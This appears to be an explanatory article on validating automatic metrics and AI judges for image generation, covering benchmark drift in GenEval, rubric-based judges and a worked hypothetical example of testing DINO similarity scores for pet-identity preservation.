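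The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer four similar questions correctly on all four attempts at each, their average fell to 85.8%. Reducing the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its score on this stricter measure by 42 percentage points for mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only 3 points for vision tasks. More reasoning may therefore do little to correct a judge's miscount.

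Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so these questions aren't a random sample of what a judge has to answer. One of the 18 models under test also assigned the causes of the errors. A second model put the visual share at 72%, which makes the figure more credible, though the two models could share a bias. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) likewise attributes 53% of 8,573 failures on a test of intuitive visual reasoning to perception.

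### When generators improve and the checker doesn't

GenEval, a popular benchmark of how well images match their prompts, uses an object detector to find and count objects and CLIP to identify their colours. When it came out in 2023, its results matched human judgment on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues retested it on eight generators, using over 23,000 human annotations, and found that it underrated newer generators by up to 17.7 percentage points. They call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in the images that generators produce.

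Part of the gap would appear even if the checker had never become less accurate. Suppose it misjudges 15% of correct images and 15% of incorrect ones. With a weak generator, it wrongly fails about as many images as it wrongly passes, so the errors roughly cancel out. A strong generator makes few incorrect images, so nearly all the checker's errors lower the generator's score. The last column of the table shows the scores that this assumption predicts from the human verdicts.

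| Generator | Correct, according to people | GenEval score | Predicted with 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| SDXL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| SD 3.5 Large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 66.2% |
| BAGEL | 87.7% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 80.2% |

A constant error rate accounts for most of the gap, but not for the low score of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GenEval ranked it below BAGEL, although people judged its images correct more often. Something about those images must have caused GenEval to make extra errors. Kamath and colleagues note, for example, that GenEval can mark a correct image of a suitcase under a table as wrong because the two objects overlap too much.

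*EPIC* (2026) reports a related check on a newer method. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of the method's images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. No human reviewed them, so some of the 190 could be GPT-5.5's mistakes.

Question-answering metrics can drift too. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three vision-language models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each model distinguished correct from incorrect images well when the image generator was older than the model, but less well when the generator was newer. A constant error rate wouldn't explain this drop in AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the share of correct images. Differences in how hard the errors are to spot could explain it. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because simple questions about single objects are easier to answer for unfamiliar images.

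### Rubrics and preferences

Recent judges often do well at predicting which of two images people prefer. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested several on MMRB2, a benchmark of image pairs that people have compared. Gemini-3-Flash chose the preferred image 70.8% of the time when it saw both, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3 and 52.6% for CLIPScore. When it scored each image separately without a rubric, it often gave both the same score, and its accuracy was 62.1%, counting each tie as half right.

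AutoRubric-T2I learns a rubric from human choices in four steps:

1. A model explains people's choices in 256 image pairs and turns the explanations into general rules.
2. A judge gives each image a probability of satisfying each rule.
3. A regression finds the weights that best predict people's choices and discards unhelpful rules.
4. The model writes new rules for pairs that the rubric still gets wrong, and the process repeats.

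The final score is the weighted sum of the probabilities. Gemini-3-Flash reached 71.4% with a learned rubric when scoring images separately, about the same as comparing them directly. Kao and colleagues report improvements from using such rubrics as training rewards. The rules are easier to inspect than a cosine, but people's overall preferences determine their weights, so a rule about lighting can outweigh one about the prompt.

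Ishikawa and colleagues' judge had a correlation of 0.78 with human scores, compared with 0.10 for DINO and 0.29 for CLIP's image–text similarity. But a CLIP-based aesthetic score, which uses neither the prompt nor the reference photographs, reached 0.51. The human scores therefore seem to reflect appearance as well as faithfulness, and five of the judge's 18 aspects concern image quality. All 12 annotators belonged to the researchers' own laboratory. The 0.78 correlation is good evidence that the judge predicts these annotators' scores, but weaker evidence that it measures faithfulness.

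Averaging 18 aspects also hides single failures. If one aspect falls from 5 to 1, the average drops by only 4/18, or 0.22 points. The separate ratings are more useful for finding out what went wrong. *UniGenBench++* (2025), for example, has its judge check explicit requirements, which made it possible to trace and classify 168 disagreements between the judge and people.

### Cost, repeatability and hidden changes

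Embedding scores are still faster to compute. Ishikawa and colleagues' method needs 18 GPT-4o ratings per image, or 12,960 for the 720 images in their human study.

Judges can also give different verdicts on the same input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models compared the same pairs of texts repeatedly, and their preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average. It took a majority vote of 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. Reducing the randomness of the models' outputs helped but didn't remove the problem.

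Some image judges look much steadier. *InfoEdit* (2026) had Gemini-3.1-Pro grade 800 edited infographics from each of two models five times. Gemini's agreement with the human majority averaged 92% to 94%, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. The average is therefore stable, but individual verdicts could still change between runs if the changes cancelled out. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) studies a further weakness of judges that compare images: their choice can depend on which other images are included, whereas a cosine for one image and one prompt doesn't.

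Changes in the judge's version are harder to detect. Kamath and colleagues warn that GPT-4o, which many benchmarks use as a judge, is closed, changes over time and may be withdrawn. A lab that repeats an evaluation a year later could mistake a change in the judge for progress in the generator. Kamath and colleagues recommend open models, whose weights an evaluator can save. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) follows this approach and has a second open model from another developer answer the same questions. Comparing the answers can reveal errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that both make.

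Repeatability is an advantage of any fixed local model, including CLIP, DINO, RefVNLI and an open model running VQAScore. Bartkowiak and colleagues also object that judges such as GPT-4o are not differentiable, so a developer can't calculate how each pixel affects the rating. VQAScore from an open model doesn't have this limitation in principle, since the probability of "Yes" is a smooth function of the image. Calculating its gradient takes more computation than calculating a small CLIP encoder's, and using that gradient to adjust an image could exploit the model's errors, as CLIP guidance can exploit CLIP's.

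## How can a similarity score be validated before it is relied on?

Cosine similarity takes less compute than a multimodal judge and is more repeatable, so a team may still prefer it if it works for their task. As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose a company that prints calendars of customers' pets wants to use DINO scores to choose between two subject-driven generators, A and B.

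### Writing down the claim

The team first states the claim it needs to validate, which is that the generator with the higher average DINO score preserves pets' identities better on customers' prompts. The team will switch generators only for a gain of at least 0.2 points on a five-point rating scale. It also wants its software to keep the highest-scoring of several images for each order, but that use needs separate evidence.

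The team records all this before it collects any ratings, so it can't adjust the test to suit the results. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) committed a time-stamped plan for its image-selection study before any labelling tasks or labels existed.

A model can score well by reproducing its reference images, as Li and Zhu warn, so the team next collects six photographs of each pet. It gives the generators three and compares their outputs with the other three. The team samples 160 pets from past orders, with one prompt each, and sets 80 of them aside in case it has to revise the score.

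### Collecting ratings that can serve as a standard

Raters see the three held-back photographs beside a generated image and rate from 1 to 5 how well the image preserves the animal's identity. They answer separate questions about the background and the prompt. Five people rate each image without knowing which generator made it. The team uses images from A, B and four older generators, so 80 pets give 480 images and 2,400 identity ratings.

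The form of the question can matter as much as the number of raters. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had six trained annotators rate visible flaws in images from 1 to 5, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.39 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.50). When the annotators marked the flawed areas with a brush instead, agreement was 0.82 (0.56 to 0.89).

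Reference pictures also helped the annotators, who answered "unsure" to questions about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters 63% of the time without pictures and 2.5% of the time with them. Alpha rose from 0.47 to 0.57, and to 0.64 when they could give graded answers. The intervals for these three values overlap, so the fall in "unsure" answers is the clearer result.

Eldesokey and colleagues found that 20 prompts per skill were too few for stable estimates but 30 were enough, and that agreement stabilized with four or five annotators. Some of the stability across annotator groups comes from overlap, since any two groups of five chosen from the same six people share at least four members. Thirty prompts were enough to compare ways of asking, but comparing generators that perform similarly may need many more.

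Raters may also not know the subject well enough to judge a likeness. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) lets only the person shown, or people who know them, make that judgment. Familiarity may also matter for pets, so some owners rate images of their own animals to test whether they notice things that strangers miss.

Questions with known answers can show whether raters are paying attention, so the team validating the score can mix in real photographs of the same pet and of look-alikes. To study realism, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*) showed over 1,000 participants one image at a time and asked whether it was real or generated. They criticise a similar study for giving people no training and asking a vaguer question.

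Raters should work alone, and the team should calculate their agreement before anyone discusses the disputed images. Discussion would raise the agreement score, but the increase wouldn't show that the question was any clearer. *KnowVis* (2026) follows this order, after a training session and a qualifying test, and reports an alpha of 0.72 from the initial ratings.

In the example, one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.44, and the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 0.80. By the noise formula given earlier, even a perfect metric would correlate with that average at only about 0.89.

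### Which images should the score put in order?

A correlation over all the images can hide a complete failure to rank generators. Suppose three generators each draw a terrier and a black cat:

| | Terrier: score | Terrier: rating | Cat: score | Cat: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator P | 0.50 | 3 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Generator Q | 0.55 | 2 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Generator R | 0.60 | 1 | 0.85 | 3 |

Over all six images, the correlation between score and rating is 0.54. But the score ranks the generators in the reverse order of their ratings, both for each animal and on average. The correlation is positive only because the cat gets higher scores and ratings than the terrier, whichever generator draws them.

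Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, separate two kinds of agreement. If xᵢⱼ is the score and zᵢⱼ the rating of generator i's output for input j, then

across generators = correlation over i of (average over j of xᵢⱼ, average over j of zᵢⱼ)

within inputs = average over j of [correlation over i of (xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)]

The within-input and across-generator correlations both equal −1 in the table, but they can differ because averaging over many inputs removes much of the noise in individual scores. In the company's data, the correlation is 0.50 over all images, 0.35 within inputs and 0.80 across the six generators.

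Choosing a generator requires agreement across generators, but choosing the best of several images for one order requires agreement within one generator's images of the same pet. None of these three figures measures the second kind of agreement, so the team has to test it separately.

### How uncertain is the agreement?

The correlation of 0.80 is based on six generators, and the usual approximation gives it a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.98. That approximation assumes the data are normally distributed, but bootstrapping does not. To bootstrap, the evaluator resamples the data with replacement, recalculates the correlation, repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

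With three generators, every possible draw can be listed. Suppose the score orders two of the three pairs correctly, for a Kendall's tau of 0.33. There are 27 ways to draw three generators with replacement:

| Generators drawn | Number of draws | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | 0.33 |
| Only two, which the score orders correctly | 12 | 1 |
| Only two, which the score orders wrongly | 6 | −1 |
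| Only one, three times | 3 | undefined |

The middle 95% of the usable draws runs from −1 to 1, so the team can infer almost nothing about a fourth generator from three. Even 16 systems may not be enough. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports an interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for a word-overlap metric on 16 summarisation systems.

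The reliability of a confidence interval also depends on what the evaluator resamples. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) calculated 95% intervals from half of the systems and inputs in three datasets, then checked whether the intervals contained the correlation in the other half. Intervals from resampling only the inputs contained it 58% to 70% of the time. Resampling the systems as well raised this to between 82% and 98%.

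*TextCanvasBench* (2026) has three people rate the images that each of nine generators made for 100 prompts. It computes its interval by resampling whole prompts, so the interval describes those nine generators and does not extend to a new one. Resampling prompts also doesn't capture a generator's own randomness if it made only one image per prompt, as *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) notes about its own intervals.

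The correlation over all images is 0.50. When the company resamples pets, keeping all the images of each pet together, it gets an interval of 0.38 to 0.61 for this correlation. The interval is much narrower because it is based on 80 pets.

Systems of similar quality are even harder to rank. Deutsch and colleagues found that published summarisation systems typically beat earlier ones by about 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, a word-overlap metric. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, the metric's agreement with people was close to zero. A correlation that includes four outdated generators may likewise be weak evidence that the score can separate A from B.

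Running the automatic metric on the whole test set, rather than only the sample that people rated, removes some of the uncertainty with little effort. When Deutsch and colleagues automatically scored all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 that people had rated, the confidence intervals shrank by an average of 51% on one dataset and 16% on another.

### Changing one thing at a time

Next, the team tests whether the score responds to the animal or to its surroundings. A contrast pair shows two different animals in the same scene. An invariance pair shows the same animal in two scenes. The company photographs terriers and look-alikes on a lawn and on a beach, then compares each picture with another photograph of the original terrier on the lawn. The average DINO scores are:

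| | Lawn | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Same terrier | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Look-alike | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Replacing the dog with a look-alike lowers the score by 0.11 to 0.12, while moving the scene from the lawn to the beach lowers it by 0.32 to 0.33. The wrong dog on the lawn therefore scores 0.81 and the right dog on the beach only 0.60, so a generator that ignored the prompt and drew a look-alike on the lawn could outscore one that followed the prompt.

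Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a large scale in *NearID*. They took two or three images of each object on different backgrounds and used image generators to paint a different but similar object into each scene. An encoder passes a comparison if it scores the same object on another background higher than the similar object on the same background.

| Encoder | Comparisons passed | Objects for which it passed every comparison |
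|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20.9% | 10.3% |
| DINOv2 | 34.6% | 20.4% |
| SigLIP2 | 48.8% | 30.7% |
| SigLIP2 with NearID training | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Random scores would pass half the comparisons, so CLIP and DINOv2 did worse than chance. The images of the same object were generated from 3D models, and some may differ from the original, which would make the test harder than it should be. On a related test in which only part of an object changed, CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP2 passed no comparisons. The company should therefore include small changes too, such as removing a white patch from a terrier's ear.

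A score that passes such a test can still correlate poorly with human ratings. An encoder trained with one of the methods that Cvejic and colleagues tried passed nearly 100% of the comparisons, but its correlation with human ratings of personalised images was only 0.14, compared with 0.52 for SigLIP2 without the training. The encoder had learned to reject look-alikes but had become much worse at measuring how serious a difference was. Their final version avoided this problem and reached a correlation of 0.55.

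### Filling in the multitrait-multimethod table

The team uses the pairs to find what can change the score, and the ratings to judge how much this matters in the generators' actual outputs. The team also adds a background score, the DINO similarity after masking out the pet, and fills in the table, with reliabilities on the diagonal.

| | DINO score | Background score | Rated identity | Rated background similarity |
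|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO score | 1.00 | | | |
| Background score | 0.75 | 1.00 | | |
| Rated identity | **0.50** | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Rated background similarity | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The DINO score fails as a measure of identity, despite a respectable correlation of 0.50 with rated identity, because it correlates at 0.60 with rated background similarity, which it isn't supposed to measure. Bootstrapping the difference of 0.10 gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the difference, since correcting for it gives correlations of 0.56 and 0.65, respectively.

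Holding photographs back didn't prevent the problem, because customers photograph their pets in the same few rooms and gardens. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) similarly warns about generators that memorise the scenes and style of their training photographs.

The score still contains some information about identity, since its correlation with rated identity is 0.45 when rated background similarity is held constant. The team therefore revises it by masking out the background in every image before encoding. They test the new version on the 80 pets they set aside, because the first 80 prompted the revision and might make it look better than it is. The masked score correlates at 0.62 with rated identity and 0.28 with rated background similarity. When the team repeats the photograph test, the right terrier on the beach scores 0.72 and the look-alike on the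 lawn scores 0.58.

### Has either generator already used the encoder?

The team then asks whether DINO, or a closely related model, was used to train either generator, filter its training data or guide its outputs. It finds that B's developer used DINOv2 to choose training images, which could give B higher scores without making its pets any more recognisable.

We can check this by comparing images that people rated about the same. Among images rated about 4, B's masked scores average 0.03 higher than A's. B's overall lead is only 0.04, so most of it may come from this advantage. If B really is better, noisy ratings can also produce a small gap like this, so the check works best with several raters per image.

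Rescoring images with other metrics is a weaker check. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) selected images using HPSv2 and counted how often their scores also improved on HPSv3, ImageReward and PickScore. HPSv2 and PickScore are both retrained versions of CLIP, so they may make the same errors.

*AutoRef* (2026) searched for the generation procedure that one vision-language model scored highest, then had four people compare its images with the base generator's, without the search's score. They preferred the new procedure's images in 70% of comparisons and the base generator's in 17%, so the gains weren't confined to the automatic evaluator.

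### Selecting harder until people disagree

The team still has to test whether the software can safely keep the highest-scoring image for each order. For each of the 80 pets, the team has B make 64 images and shuffles them. It then selects the highest-scoring image from the first 4, from the first 16 and from all 64. People rate these selected images along with the first image in the shuffled order.

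Some ratings can be reused, because the winner among 4 images is sometimes also the winner among 16. Each pet needs ratings for an average of 1 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3.25 different images, or 260 for 80 pets. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* uses a similar shortcut for pass-or-fail verdicts. With the images in a fixed random order, the first image and the first one that passes determine the choice for every group size from 1 to 32.

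| Images to choose from | Average masked score | Rated identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 0.77 | 3.3 |

As the software chooses from more images, the score keeps rising, but the ratings nearly stop rising after 4 images and fall after 16. The bootstrap interval for the change in ratings from 4 to 16 images is −0.1 to 0.3, so there may be no benefit. From 16 to 64, the interval is −0.5 to −0.1. The images chosen from 64 also score higher than real photographs of the same pet in different places, which average 0.72. The team lets the software choose from up to four images.

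A selector's gain is easier to interpret when compared with what a perfect selector could gain. In a set of images with nine candidates per prompt, *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* reports that the best-rated candidate was 0.62 points above a random one on a five-point scale. This somewhat overstates the possible gain, because the best of nine noisy ratings is partly luck. The company's gain of 0.4 points from four images is substantial by that standard.

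Selecting outputs with an automatic judge doesn't always make its verdicts diverge from human judgment. When *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* used automatic judges to pick a correct image from eight, the judges accepted the chosen image for 68.8% of prompts and people did for 69.8%. Those judges weren't embedding scores, and the result doesn't cover stronger selection.

### Combining the score with the ratings

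The team still has to choose between A and B. On the 80 rated pets, people rate B only 0.10 points higher, with an interval of −0.12 to 0.32. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show how to improve such an estimate with automatic scores for thousands of unrated inputs:

estimate = H + λ × (M_unrated − M_rated)

H is the average difference in human ratings, M is the average difference in metric scores, calculated separately for the rated and unrated inputs, and λ converts score points into rating points. If H is 0.10, λ is 4, and B's lead in masked score is 0.04 on the rated pets and 0.05 on another 4,000 unrated ones, the estimate is 0.10 + 4 × (0.05 − 0.04) = 0.14. B's smaller lead on the rated pets suggests that they were slightly unfavourable to B, and the formula corrects for that.

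B's unfair advantage of 0.03 cancels out because it affects both averages equally. This works only if the rated pets are a random sample of the same population. The method saves a share of ratings roughly equal to the squared correlation between the human and metric differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%.

The new interval is −0.04 to 0.32, which still includes both zero and the 0.2-point difference the team was looking for. Narrowing it to ±0.10 would take about 250 rated pets, compared with about 380 without the score. For a single choice between two generators, the score saves some rating work but doesn't replace the raters.

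### What to report

*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) finds that researchers have validated text metrics on different tasks, with different correlation measures and with human judgments of varying quality, which makes the results hard to compare. A short record would help readers to interpret the score and repeat the test. The company's might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Encoder | DINOv2, base size, with the exact weights file |
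| Preprocessing | pet cut out with a named segmentation model; images with no detectable pet count as failures |
| Scale | plain cosine; 0.72 for real photographs of one pet in different places, 0.58 for look-alikes |
| Comparison target | three photographs per pet that the generator never received |
| Human ceiling | five raters per image, reliability 0.80, highest possible correlation about 0.89 |
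| Agreement with rated identity | 0.62 over all images, interval 0.52 to 0.71, resampling pets |
| Known blind spots | small markings, extra limbs, an advantage of about 0.03 for generator B |
| Permitted uses | choosing among up to four of B's images; comparing generators in combination with human ratings |
| Uses without support | ranking generators by score alone; training or guiding a generator |

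The entry for missing pets matters because excluding those images would hide a generator's worst failures. The permitted uses should also list which kinds of subject the score can be used for. In *MIBE* (2026), a test on images with several subjects, the face-recognition model ArcFace agreed with people on 87.2% of judgments involving human references, while the general metrics, including CLIP and DINOv2, agreed only weakly. However, ArcFace is built for human faces, so it can't be used to judge pets.

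The record applies only to the conditions tested, so the company would have to repeat the procedure for a new generator, a different encoder or a request for portraits of the owners.
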